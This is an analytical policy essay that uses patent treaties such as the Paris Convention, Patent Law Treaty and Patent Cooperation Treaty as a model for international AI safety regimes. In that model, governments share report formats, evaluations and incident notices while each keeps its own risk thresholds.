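# Procedural harmonization without substantive agreement as a model for international AI safety regimes

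## What would be common and what each country would keep

Procedural harmonization is agreement among countries on how things are filed, tested, reported and exchanged, but not on what results are acceptable. Patent law has a good deal of it. Countries have negotiated over patents since the Paris Convention of 1883, and in June 2000 they adopted a treaty on filing formalities. Later that year they began work on a second treaty, which would have been a substantive agreement on what deserves a patent. Those talks went on hold in 2006 after countries disagreed, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Governments could in principle treat the most capable AI models the same way, by agreeing on common safety reports, tests and incident notices but not on how much risk is too much.

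### How a patent office reaches a decision

A patent is a private right over an invention. A government authority grants the right, which has legal effect only in that authority's country or region, as WIPO's *Innovation and Intellectual Property* explains. Where no patent exists, anyone may make, use, import or sell the invention. An inventor who wants protection in ten countries must therefore obtain patents that cover all ten, and may succeed in only six.

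Offices differ in detail, but WIPO's *How to Protect Inventions through Patents* describes four main steps. The office first checks that the documents are complete and that the applicant has paid the fee. It then searches for "prior art", the knowledge that existed before the filing date, and lists what it finds in a search report. In the third step, substantive examination, an examiner compares the invention with that prior art and asks whether it is new, whether it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, whether it has a practical use, whether the application explains it well enough for others to carry it out, and whether the law allows patents on that kind of thing. Finally, the examiner may grant the application as it stands, change the scope of what it claims, or refuse it, according to *Patent Granting Procedure*, a guide from the International Renewable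 Energy Agency.

The first two steps are much easier to share than the last two. If an inventor describes a device in a journal article and files for a patent eight months later, a competent search in any country will find the article. In a country with no grace period for an inventor's own disclosures, the article can make the invention unpatentable because it is no longer new. In a country with a twelve-month grace period, the article may do no harm, but where the period is six months, the inventor has filed too late to benefit from it. The same search result can therefore lead to different outcomes in different countries without anyone making a mistake. National laws also differ in the subject matter they exclude, which often includes mathematical methods, plant varieties, surgical methods and computer programs as such.

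### Frontier models and how developers and governments check them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, so the models that qualify change as AI advances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but both are now far less capable than the leading models.

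An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) draws on one that records how far AI agents get through a 32-step attack on a corporate network in a controlled environment. Its repeatable setting makes it useful for comparison, but it does not directly measure how often real criminals would succeed.

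Developers write their own rules for acting on such results, in safety frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, compared twelve published frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. The rules are not very consistent across developers. When Anterola and colleagues compared these three developers' rules on cyberattacks in July 2026, they found two thresholds at OpenAI, one at Google DeepMind and none at Anthropic, which had dropped the category from its framework that February.

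An incident report is a notice that something has gone wrong with a model, or nearly has. Patent procedure has no close counterpart. The nearest is opposition, in which outsiders contest a patent before or after it is granted. But an invention does not usually become more dangerous after the patent office has finished with the application, whereas a model's risks may become apparent only when it is used.

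### Three kinds of cut-off

Much confusion about "thresholds" comes from using one word for three things.

A risk threshold is the level of expected harm above which a government or developer will not accept a model without further safeguards. For example, under US aviation guidance, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

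A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers extra safeguards and stands in for a risk threshold. For instance, OpenAI's "High" level for cyber risk covers a model that can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

A coverage trigger determines who must file a report. For example, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and this presumption creates reporting duties.

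Koessler and colleagues explain why compute, capability and risk thresholds coexist. Training compute is easy to measure early but is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Capabilities are a better proxy. Risk is what people care about, but estimates of it are still unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

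Two governments could use the same test and agree on every number in it, yet make different decisions about an AI model. Anterola and colleagues express the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the damage from each success. The harm due to AI is that product with the model available minus the product without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises P from 2 to 3 percent, that attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, and that each success does $1 million of damage. The added harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $100 million a year. A government with a risk threshold of $50 million would demand more safeguards, while one with a threshold of $500 million would not.

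In practice they would probably diverge sooner, because an evaluation mostly helps estimate P. It provides little information about the number of attackers, and Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative.

### The proposal

Governments would agree on the contents and layout of safety reports and incident notices, and on how to run evaluations and record what happened. They would also agree on who sends what to whom, how quickly and with what confidentiality. Each government would apply its own threshold to the results.

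| Matter | Common to all | Kept by each country |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A trigger for mandatory reports | Any wider duty on smaller developers |
| Safety reports | Headings, definitions, minimum contents | Requests for further information |
| Evaluations | Test protocols and a format for results | Whether to rely on another country's test or repeat it |
| Incidents | Classes of incident, deadlines, contact points | The response |
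| Thresholds | A vocabulary for describing capabilities and harms | The level that is too high |
| Decision | Notice of the outcome to other members | Permission, conditions, delay or refusal, and penalties |

Common procedure and national judgement are not entirely separate. Patent offices don't need a rule for who must file, because inventors apply voluntarily to get a patent. AI developers would file because the law required it, so governments have to decide which developers must file. Choosing a threshold of 10^25 operations rather than 10^26 (the figure in a 2023 US executive order, since revoked) is already a judgement about which models deserve attention. So is testing for help with biological weapons but not for skill at persuasion. But neither choice commits a government to accept or refuse any particular model, and Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds as a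 first filter, not as a criterion of acceptable risk.

The Paris Declaration comes close to this arrangement. Nine governments, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed it on 9 November 2026. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardized format. They also see value in aligning how they classify incidents. The safety standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", and the text contains no common limit on risk. It is a declaration of intent with no forms or protocols attached, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

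### The alternatives on either side

A treaty could instead set the limits itself. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Under the EU's law, by contrast, developers that exceed the compute threshold take on duties but may still train the model. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

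Milder versions have wider backing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree on common capability limits and keep to them until they can better understand and monitor AI behavior. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) calls for turning this proposal into a global agreement. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

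Anterola and colleagues take a position in between, which they call "harmonization," where companies share a minimum standard and a way of measuring but are free to be stricter. They want the minimum because if one company adopts weaker triggers, the others come under pressure to match it, which is a serious objection to leaving the minimum out. Their argument concerns companies, but it also applies to countries that compete for AI investment, and common paperwork alone would not stop those countries from weakening their triggers.

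Without coordination, each government would design its own reports and tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that jurisdictions already stress different aspects of safety, and that without standard evaluation methods the resulting evidence is hard to verify or reproduce. Shared procedure would solve some of these problems. It would also help governments facing what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Common reports would let governments collect evidence before they commit to a number, though governments could also use them to justify waiting.

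The patent comparison is weakest on geography. A country that refuses a patent settles the matter for its own territory, but refusing an AI model does not settle it if developers elsewhere release the model in a form that anyone can copy and strip of its safeguards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly argues that coordination need not mean identical regulation everywhere, but must address the gaps that cross-border development and use create.

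### Where the comparison stands in the literature

Writers on international AI governance have mostly looked to models other than patent treaties. The fullest survey, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new bodies into seven types: those that build scientific consensus, build political consensus, coordinate policy, enforce restrictions, respond to emergencies, do joint research or distribute benefits. It lists 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 neglected ones, none of them a patent treaty.

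Procedural harmonization is a form of policy coordination, for which the usual precedents include the World Trade Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization. In the nearest proposal in the survey, by Trager and colleagues, states would set up their own regulators, an international body would certify each jurisdiction, and members would restrict trade with uncertified ones. The body would certify jurisdictions against common oversight standards, so the plan requires more agreement than the patent model does. The survey also cites von Ingersleben's finding that technical experts from rivals such as the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, while governments are much less willing to work together on ethical ones. This finding gives some support for adopting common methods while each country keeps its own thresholds, although working on a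 standards committee is very different from handling a developer's confidential test results as a regulator.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear precedents and judged that nuclear models "appear dominant" in proposals about catastrophic risk. (The 43 works are not themselves evidence of this, since Hatz selected them for their nuclear content.) More recent work still uses nuclear precedents. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, draw on nuclear weapons and infectious disease, and *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) draws on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization, among others.

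The IAEA sets safety standards, inspects nuclear programs and passes on information in emergencies. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) points out that its founding required consensus that the danger was real, which is still missing for AI. The agency cannot punish anyone. When it found Iran in breach of its obligations, it reported the case to the UN Security Council, and what followed depended on the major powers. So even the favorite model of a strong regime leaves enforcement largely to national governments. The patent model differs mainly in letting them set the standard too.

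Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without close similarity, because it supplies concepts and warnings as well as designs to copy. Patents are useful in this way because they provide a worked-out distinction between procedure and substance, and a long record of what happened when countries tried to move from harmonizing procedure to harmonizing substance. However, they provide no evidence that harmonizing procedure makes a dangerous technology safer.

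### Four tests

A regime of this kind could succeed as administration and fail as safety policy, so it needs separate tests for each.

1. Does it reduce duplicated work? An inventor who applies country by country pays for separate fees, translations and local agents. The equivalent for AI would be a developer answering the same questions in several formats, or several institutes running the same test on one model.

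2. Does it produce comparable evidence? Two institutes that test the same model should get results that a third government can set side by side, and any difference should come from the model or the conditions of the test and not from the way each institute keeps score.

3. Does that evidence change decisions? Some developer or government should act differently because of a report, by adding a safeguard, say, or by delaying a release. Well-kept files that nobody acts on would pass the first two tests and fail this one.

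4. Does it reduce risk that crosses borders? A country may read the evidence, refuse a model and remain exposed to it because a neighbor accepted it. The regime passes only if people in the refusing country end up safer, whether because the developer changed the model for everyone, because other governments tightened their own rules, or because a warning arrived in time to act on.

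## How the patent treaties separated procedure from substance

Governments that want to harmonize only procedure must first decide what counts as procedure. The patent treaties do not define it in general terms. Their drafters worked case by case, sometimes listing everything a patent office may require of an applicant and sometimes stating that a whole field of law was left to each country.

### Equal treatment, priority and independence

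The Paris Convention of 1883 is the oldest of these treaties. Governments have revised it several times, and WIPO publishes the text as amended in 1979.

Article 2 of the Paris Convention requires each member country to give nationals of other members the same patent advantages as its own nationals, provided they meet the same "conditions and formalities". It sets no standard for how good those advantages must be. Raghavan (2000), a journalist reporting on a WIPO meeting, gave the example of US law, which did not count the oral knowledge of communities abroad as prior knowledge but did count articles in scientific journals. Because the law treated applicants of every member nationality alike, it did not breach the Convention.

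Article 4 gives applicants a right of priority. If an inventor files in Brazil on 1 March, publishes an article about the invention in June, and files in Japan the following February, the second filing comes within twelve months of the first. The Japanese office therefore cannot refuse it because of the June article or a rival's April application. This protection applies even if the Brazilian application fails, because that application only has to be adequate to establish its filing date, "whatever may be the subsequent fate of the application".

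Article 4bis of the Paris Convention makes national patents for the same invention independent of one another. If a Brazilian court cancels an inventor's patent, the inventor's Japanese patent stays in force unless it is invalidated under Japanese law.

Governments could apply the rules on equal treatment and independence to AI with little change. Each government would require the same reports and tests from foreign and domestic developers, and one country's approval or refusal would not bind another. The priority rule is less useful, because a developer gains no right by reporting first.

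The Paris Convention mixes procedure and substance. A priority date is set by a filing, but it determines which earlier publications count against an invention, so it can decide whether the invention is new. Under Article 4quater, a country may not refuse a patent on the ground that its own law restricts sales of the product, which is a substantive rule about what can be patented. Article 2(3) expressly reserves to each country its laws on judicial and administrative procedure. Members had agreed on a few points of substance and kept control over much of their procedure, nearly the reverse of what later treaties did.

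### One deposit for every office

A written description may not be enough to explain an invention that involves a living microorganism, so some patent offices allow or require the inventor to deposit a sample. The Budapest Treaty of 1977 spares inventors from making a separate deposit for each country. Under the text published by WIPO, a member that allows or requires deposits must recognize one made with "any international depositary authority" and may not add its own requirements on matters the treaty covers.

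A country that recognizes a deposit accepts only that it was made on the stated date and that any sample the depositary supplies comes from the deposited organism. Recognition does not commit the country to accepting that the organism is new or that the inventor deserves a patent.

The host country vouches for a depositary by sending WIPO's director general a written assurance that the institution is impartial, has the necessary staff and facilities, and serves every depositor on the same terms. Other members do not inspect it in advance. Another member can later ask the treaty's assembly to withdraw the depositary's status, but it must first give the host country its reasons and six months to fix the problem. Withdrawal requires two-thirds of the votes cast.

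The equivalent for AI would be for other governments to recognize that a named institute ran a specified test on a specified version of a model on a given date, without conceding that the test was the right one or that the result was good enough. The version would need to be identified with particular care, because developers update their models and a result for one version may not hold for the next.

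The chapter that contains these rules is confusingly titled "Substantive Provisions". "Substantive" here only distinguishes the treaty's working rules from its administrative ones.

### A ceiling on paperwork

The Patent Law Treaty (PLT) of 2000 covers only formalities. Negotiators turned to it after an attempt at a wider treaty failed in the early 1990s, and they set a maximum on what members may require rather than a single worldwide procedure. Under Article 6(1), no member may impose requirements on the form or contents of an application "different from or additional to" a permitted list. Most of that list comes from the Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT), the 1970 treaty that lets one international application and one search serve many national offices. A country may ask for less. According to WIPO's *Explanatory Notes on the Patent Law Treaty and Regulations*, the procedure is therefore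 not completely uniform, but an applicant who meets the maximum can be sure of satisfying every member's formal rules.

The filing date is the exception, because countries can be neither stricter nor more lenient than the treaty in granting one. An office must grant a filing date when it has received an indication that the papers are meant as an application, a way to identify or contact the applicant, and something that looks like a description, in any language.

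Other articles limit what an office can do about mistakes. An office may demand evidence on most formal matters only if it reasonably doubts what the applicant has stated. Under Article 10, most formal defects found after the grant are not grounds for revoking or invalidating the patent, unless the owner intended fraud.

A ceiling on formal requirements suits patents because the PLT exists to protect applicants from excessive paperwork, whereas safety reports exist to protect the public. Under an AI agreement built on the same principle, a government could ask developers for less than the common report but not for more, when protecting the public calls for the reverse. An AI agreement would need to set minimum contents as well as limit needless differences in layout. The filing-date rule is a precedent for a treaty requirement that governments can neither add to nor reduce. Article 10 would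 also need to change. A wrong heading should not keep a model off the market, but a missing test result could be grounds for doing so, because it may conceal the danger that the report is supposed to reveal.

The PLT has far fewer members than the PCT, which gained its 159th member state in 2026, according to WIPO's *PCT Highlights*. Mulder (2014), in *Patent Law Treaty*, counted 11 countries when the PLT came into force in 2005 and 36 contracting parties in October 2014. WIPO's *Patent Law Treaty* (2025) lists Belarus, Antigua and Barbuda, and Canada among those that joined later, and the Dutch government's *Patent Law Treaty* page adds the Eurasian Patent Organization, for which the treaty took effect in March 2026. That makes at least 40 parties, not all of them states. Algeria, Austria, Belgium and Brazil all signed the PLT on 2 June 2000, but the Dutch government's table lists no ratification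 by any of them.

The PCT is thirty years older, but part of the gap probably comes from the PLT's design. Member offices must apply the simpler rules to applicants of any nationality. Brazilian inventors therefore already benefit from them in Canada, and ratifying the treaty would mainly restrict Brazil's own office. An AI agreement that offered developers a common form but gave member governments nothing in return would have the same weakness.

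Mulder also criticizes the drafting, and concludes that the PLT did not achieve its goals. Too many provisions use the phrase "may require", which lets each country decide whether to demand a translation, a fee or, for most procedures, a local representative. Two members can thus comply fully and still run different procedures. Mulder blames the eagerness to conclude a treaty after the earlier failure. WIPO cannot correct the divergence, because it only keeps the treaty's records and has no power to interpret the treaty officially.

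This criticism is somewhat unfair to the treaty, since its drafters chose to set a maximum set of requirements rather than a single procedure. It would be more damaging to an AI agreement. Patent applicants can manage with optional requirements, but governments cannot compare safety reports on an item that half the developers left out.

### The clauses that reserve substance

Two clauses protect national control over what can be patented. Article 27(5) of WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT)* preserves each country's freedom to set "such substantive conditions of patentability as it desires". Article 2(2) of the *Patent Law Treaty (PLT)*, adopted thirty years later, uses nearly the same wording to preserve the freedom to set "such requirements of the applicable substantive law relating to patents as it desires".

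Neither clause defines "substantive". The official notes from 1970, in WIPO's *Final Text of the Treaty and Notes*, give novelty, inventive step, industrial applicability and exclusions of certain subject matter as examples. Some countries at the time refused patents on food, chemicals or medicines. The drafters thought the distinction between substance and procedure was so plain that it "could go without saying".

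The PCT needs a definition of prior art so that searchers know what to look for, but prior art also helps determine whether an invention is new. Article 27 therefore makes the definition apply "exclusively for the purposes of the international procedure". A national office can receive a search based on the common definition and then judge the invention by its own. Article 27(6) lets a country demand evidence on any substantive condition in its law, and Article 27(8) lets it apply measures it considers necessary for national security.

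A similar clause in an AI agreement might read:

> Nothing in this agreement limits a party's freedom to decide how much risk from an AI model it will accept, or to allow, restrict, delay or refuse a model under its own law. Definitions of capabilities, harms and incidents in this agreement apply only to reports, tests and notices under it. A party may require further evidence on any matter relevant to its own decision. Nothing in this agreement prevents a party from taking measures it considers necessary for its national security.

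The sentence on definitions is the most valuable part for an AI safety regime to borrow. Governments could agree on what "able to automate a cyberattack" means in a test report without agreeing that a model with this ability is too dangerous to release.

The sentence on further evidence is necessary but could defeat the purpose of the agreement, because a developer that must answer twelve extra questionnaires gains little from a common form. One remedy would be to require each government to publish its extra questions and explain why the common report does not answer them.

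A national security exception is harder to adapt to AI. Most inventions have no bearing on national security, so a broad exception does little harm to a patent treaty. But some of the most important findings about frontier models concern cyberattacks and weapons, and a government could use the exception to withhold nearly everything that other members most need to know. A narrower exception would let it withhold technical details, such as working attack code, but not the fact that a test or an incident had raised concern.

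### Colombia's two paragraphs

Countries that disagree about a rule are likely to disagree about whether it is substantive, and no reservation clause can settle that question. Such a disagreement arose in September 1999, nine months before governments adopted the PLT, when Colombia proposed an addition to the draft.

The proposal, which WIPO's *Protection of Biological and Genetic Resources* (1999) gives in full, had two paragraphs. One would have made patents relating to a country's biological and genetic heritage conditional on the applicant having acquired the material legally. The other would have required documents to include the registration number and a copy of the contract granting access to the genetic resources.

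The background was a series of disputes over what critics call biopiracy. Xu (2026), in *The 2024 WIPO Treaty on Genetic Resources*, describes one over turmeric, a traditional remedy in India. In 1995 the US patent office granted two scientists a patent on using it to heal wounds. The Indian government later successfully challenged the patent on the grounds that the use was not new. An examiner who knew where the material and the idea had come from might have refused the patent at the start.

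Colombia presented its proposal as concerning "procedural or formal aspects". According to WIPO's minutes, thirteen countries supported it, including China, India, Mexico and South Africa. Germany replied that the proposal raised issues of substantive law and did not belong in the treaty. The United States, Japan, France, South Korea, Romania and the European Community agreed.

The text partly supported each side. Legal acquisition of the material is a condition for getting a patent, while a contract number is only an item on a form. But an office that refused every application without a contract number would be using the form to enforce the condition. The delegations also divided fairly closely along their interests, with many countries rich in biodiversity on one side and most of the large patent-holding economies on the other.

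Raghavan made a stronger objection to keeping the issue out, arguing that a treaty that makes filing easier without settling access to genetic resources helps the companies that patent them but not the countries that supply them. The United States was not a party to the Convention on Biological Diversity, so it could avoid that convention's obligations and still use the patent treaties to assert its companies' rights. The same complaint could arise over AI if common reports made it quicker to release models worldwide while countries with few developers got no say over the risks.

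Countries disagreed even about fees at the 1999 meeting. Sudan wanted a recommendation on lower fees for inventors, and India described its own reductions of 60 to 80 percent for individual applicants. Japan answered that fee reductions were a matter of national public policy. The committee sent the question to informal consultations, and the PLT leaves fees to each country.

Colombia's proposal went to other meetings, and in 2000 WIPO's members set up a separate committee on genetic resources and traditional knowledge. Okediji (2025), in *Making Room at the Table*, traces that committee directly to the crisis over the proposal. WIPO's members adopted a treaty on the matter on 24 May 2024, nearly 25 years after Colombia raised it. Under the treaty, patent applicants must disclose the country of origin or the source of any genetic resources their invention is based on, and do the same for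 associated traditional knowledge. An invention is "based on" a resource if the resource was necessary for it and it depends on the resource's specific properties.

Okediji calls the result a "formalities treaty" because it sets no standard for what can be patented. But one of its stated objectives is to prevent patents on inventions that are not new or inventive, so it is a filing rule with a substantive purpose. It also requires less than Colombia asked for, since applicants must say where the material came from but do not have to prove a right to it.

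It is not yet clear that the new treaty's compromise works. Okediji expected significant hurdles to ratification and implementation. Xu finds the trigger, scope and enforcement of the duty ambiguous, and notes that the treaty does not cover digital sequence information, the genetic data that researchers can now use without handling the organism. Xu also identifies a conflict with the PCT. Whether a statement of origin counts as procedure or substance still matters under Article 27 of the PCT, because a country may demand it as evidence on a substantive condition but may not add it to the common requirements for the "form or contents" of an international application.

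### Sorting the rules of an AI agreement

The reservation clauses suggest a way to sort AI rules into procedure and substance, which no treaty yet does. A rule is substantive if a country could not follow it without changing its own law on which models it permits. Any other rule is mixed if a different version of it would change which dangers governments find out about, and otherwise procedural.

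By this test, Colombia's demand for legal acquisition was substantive and its demand for a contract number was mixed. The table applies the test to eight rules that an AI agreement might contain and shows whether each should be a minimum, which countries may exceed, or a maximum, as in the PLT.

| Rule | Type | Reason | Common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report format | Procedure | The same facts fit under any sensible headings | Maximum: no country may insist on its own layout |
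| Coverage trigger | Mixed | Filing a report restricts no model, but governments may never hear of models below the trigger | Minimum: countries may cover more developers |
| Effort spent drawing out a model's abilities | Mixed | A weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe | Minimum, with the actual effort on record |
| Incident classes | Procedure | They are labels for events that developers must report anyway | Identical everywhere |
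| Definition of catastrophe | Mixed | It determines which harms developers assess, and is half of a risk threshold | Identical, but for reports only |
| Disclosure of internal models | Mixed | It is a filing duty that extends oversight to models nobody has released | Minimum |
| Pass mark | Substance | It decides which results are acceptable | None |
| Power to block release | Substance | A country that permits every release would have to change its law | None |

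Some of these classifications depend on details. A list of incident classes, for example, is procedural only if the duty to report does not depend on it. If developers had to report only events that fit a class, a new kind of accident could go unreported, and the list would be mixed.

The effort spent on testing can have the same effect as a threshold, even though it looks like a technical matter for laboratories. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 3 percent of attempts. An institute that tries once has a 3 percent chance of seeing it succeed, while one that tries 100 times has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Two governments could both refuse any model that ever completes the task and still reach opposite decisions about this one. The government with the less thorough test would in practice have the laxer standard, even if both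 had the same rule in law.

Agreeing on a definition of catastrophe is close to agreeing on substance, because a risk threshold combines a level of harm with a probability. If members defined a catastrophe as 1,000 deaths, they would have settled the level of harm and left only the probability to national judgement. They could avoid this by following the PCT's treatment of prior art and using the definition only to determine what developers must analyze in the common report. A government worried about accidents that kill fifty people could then ask for further evidence and set its own limit.

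Internal models, which developers use inside the company before release or without ever releasing them, are the most likely cause of a dispute like the one over Colombia's proposal. A duty to disclose these models would not oblige any government to restrict them. But accepting the duty means accepting that governments have a legitimate interest in models the public cannot use, and a country whose law applies only once a model is released has not accepted that. Countries that host the leading developers would have a reason to call the duty substantive and exclude it, while countries exposed to the risks would have a reason to call it a reporting formality.

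Writing the test into the agreement would not remove those interests, but it would give negotiators something to argue about besides the label. Negotiators could also keep the settings of mixed rules out of the main text. The PLT puts most of its detailed requirements in regulations, which members can generally amend with three-fourths of the votes cast. An AI agreement could do the same with the coverage trigger's compute figure and the minimum number of test attempts, since both are likely to go out of date long before the agreement does.

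## The Patent Cooperation Treaty: one application, one search, many decisions

The PCT, which came into force in 1978 with 18 members, is the closest precedent for a single AI evaluation that many governments could use. Its members share one search for prior art, but they do not have to rely on it and may search again.

### From first filing to national decision

An inventor usually files an ordinary application at home first, and the months below are counted from its filing date. They come from WIPO's *PCT Yearly Review 2026* (2026).

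| Month | Step | Who acts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First national application | Inventor, usually at the home office | Sets the priority date |
| 12 | International application | Inventor files; a national or regional office, or WIPO, checks the form | Counts as an application in every member country |
| 16 | Search report and written opinion | A searching authority | None; both are advisory |
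| 18 | Publication | WIPO | Makes the application public |
| 22 to 28 | Optional preliminary examination | An examining authority, if the inventor asks | None; the report is advisory |
| 30 | Entry into national offices | Inventor, who pays fees and supplies translations | Starts each national procedure |
| After 30 | Examination and decision | Each national or regional office | Binding in that office's territory only |

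A searching authority is a patent office or intergovernmental organization that the treaty's assembly has appointed to do this work. Twenty-five of them issued search reports in 2025. Each report lists the prior art the examiner found and the technical fields and databases searched. The written opinion gives the examiner's preliminary view of whether the invention deserves a patent. An inventor who receives an unfavorable opinion can amend the application, withdraw it before WIPO publishes it, or continue with it unchanged.

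Member countries have firm duties at the start of this process but almost none at the end. They must treat the international application as if the inventor had filed it with them, and they must accept its common form. They do not have to accept the search or the opinion, and the treaty's reservation clause leaves them free to set their own conditions for a patent. In the United States, examiners consider the US patents cited in the search report, according to *PCT Informed Examination Request Pilot Program* (2026), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office. They also consider other cited documents if the report and copies of those documents are in the file, but they draw their own conclusions from all of this material.

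Few applicants ask for more than the compulsory search. The authorities issued about 264,000 search reports in 2025 but only 7,466 reports from the optional preliminary examination. Applicants can also ask a second authority for a supplementary search, mainly of patent documents in the language it specializes in. Authorities produced 35 supplementary reports that year, 27 of them at the European Patent Office (EPO).

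### One invention in five countries

Suppose an American inventor wants patents in the United States, Canada, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, and chooses the European Patent Office (EPO) as the searching authority, as US applicants may. None of the five countries is in Europe, so the EPO does the search but does not decide whether to grant any of the patents.

| | Searches | Advisory opinions | Binding examinations |
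|---|---|---|---|
| Without the treaty | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| With the treaty, if all five offices rely on the shared search | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| With the treaty, if all five offices repeat it | 6 | 1 | 5 |

If only some offices repeat the search, the total is one plus the number of offices that repeat it. The treaty therefore reduces the number of searches only if at least two offices rely on the shared one. If just one does, the other four repeat the search and the total is five, the same as without the treaty.

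Five binding examinations are needed in every case, because each country still makes its own decision. In this example, the treaty can save at most four searches out of ten pieces of work. Examiners may work faster with a report and an opinion already in the file, even if they search again, but a count of searches would not measure this.

### What the filing figures show

Applicants filed about 275,900 international applications in 2025, 0.7 percent more than the year before. International applications entered national or regional offices 645,100 times in 2024, the latest year with data. In 544,700 of those cases, the applicant lived outside the office's territory. These cases made up 53.3 percent of all patent applications from abroad, according to the executive summary of WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026*. Applicants filed the rest directly with foreign offices.

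The PCT's share has long been stable, at about 53 percent from 2014 to 2020 with a peak of 55.7 percent in 2021 and 2022. But IP Australia's *Filing route* (2026) found that more applicants were filing directly with the offices where they wanted protection. Use is very uneven across countries. Residents of China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany filed 78.2 percent of international applications in 2025, while residents of all low-income countries together filed 18 applications.

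These numbers don't show whether national offices relied on the shared search, how long their examiners spent on each application, or why applicants chose the treaty. They do give a rough idea of how much searching the treaty could save. There are about 2.3 national entries per international application. (The years do not match exactly, but filings have barely changed since 2020.) If every national office relied on the shared search, about 276,000 searches would serve 645,000 national applications. If every office repeated it, there would be more than 920,000 searches.

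### Delay as the main attraction

Thomas (2026) argues in *Reprioritizing International Patent Law* that the PCT has failed to reduce examination work or get national offices to share it. In Thomas's view, the treaty now worsens the inefficiencies it was meant to cure and remains popular mainly because it lets inventors delay.

The treaty looks more successful if its original purpose is read narrowly. Ford Library's *Enrolled Bill S. 24* (1975), a White House file on the law that put the treaty into effect in the United States, describes the aim as reducing the duplicated effort of *filing* separate applications around the world. The treaty has achieved that, at least until month 30. WIPO's review gives a broader aim that includes sharing work between offices, but its performance statistics cover speed and volume, not the number of national searches avoided, so they cannot be used to rebut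 Thomas's criticism.

There is little disagreement that the PCT delays the cost of filing abroad. An inventor who files directly in five countries must pay for all five by month 12, when the right of priority expires. Under the PCT, most of those costs fall due at month 30, and WIPO lists this 18-month delay among the treaty's benefits. White (2020), writing for inventors from a practitioner's perspective in *Time to ‘Think PCT’*, adds that an international application keeps an invention "patent pending" worldwide for another 18 months and often costs less than a single foreign filing.

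Delay can also save work for patent offices, which weakens Thomas's criticism somewhat. By month 30 an inventor has seen the search report and may know whether the product will sell. If the inventor gives up at that point, examiners in the other countries never have to look at the application. This reduces examination without any office relying on another's search. The filing figures do not show how often inventors drop out this way.

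The US patent office is running a pilot in which it selects some applications that have already entered the United States through the PCT and asks the applicants to review the international search report and opinion. Applicants then choose whether to proceed, wait another 12 months or abandon the application, and those who do not reply lose it. When Stites & Harbison's *New USPTO PCT Informed Examination Request (PIER) Pilot Program* described the pilot, the office had a record backlog of 1,249,845 applications, and the average application took 27.9 months. The first notices went out on 21 May 2026, according to USPTO (2026), and selection runs until April 2027.

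Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Introduces New Decision Point for PCT National Stage Applications* (2026) points out that the USPTO had not previously asked applicants who had already entered the US national stage and paid whether examination should go ahead. The office would have little reason to ask if it believed that applicants already took the shared report seriously at month 30. This gives Thomas some support, as does the offer of another year's delay. The pilot covers only the standard route, so applicants can avoid the question by filing a different kind of US application based on the same international one.

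### Whether offices reuse the search

The best evidence on what examiners do with the shared search comes from *The Choice of Examiner Patent Citations for Refusals* (Wada, 2018). The economist Tetsuo Wada studied 43,207 inventions for which applicants had sought patents in Europe, the United States and Japan. All three offices had at some stage rejected the application for each invention because of earlier patents. Wada checked whether they had relied on the same earlier patents, counting versions of one patent from different countries as the same document.

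| Offices that relied on an earlier patent | All inventions | PCT applications only |
|---|---|---|
| One | 86.0% | 85.1% |
| Two | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 2.6% |

The offices mostly gave different reasons for rejecting the same invention, and a common search report made almost no difference. If national examiners had simply adopted the international search, their reasons would have matched far more often for PCT applications.

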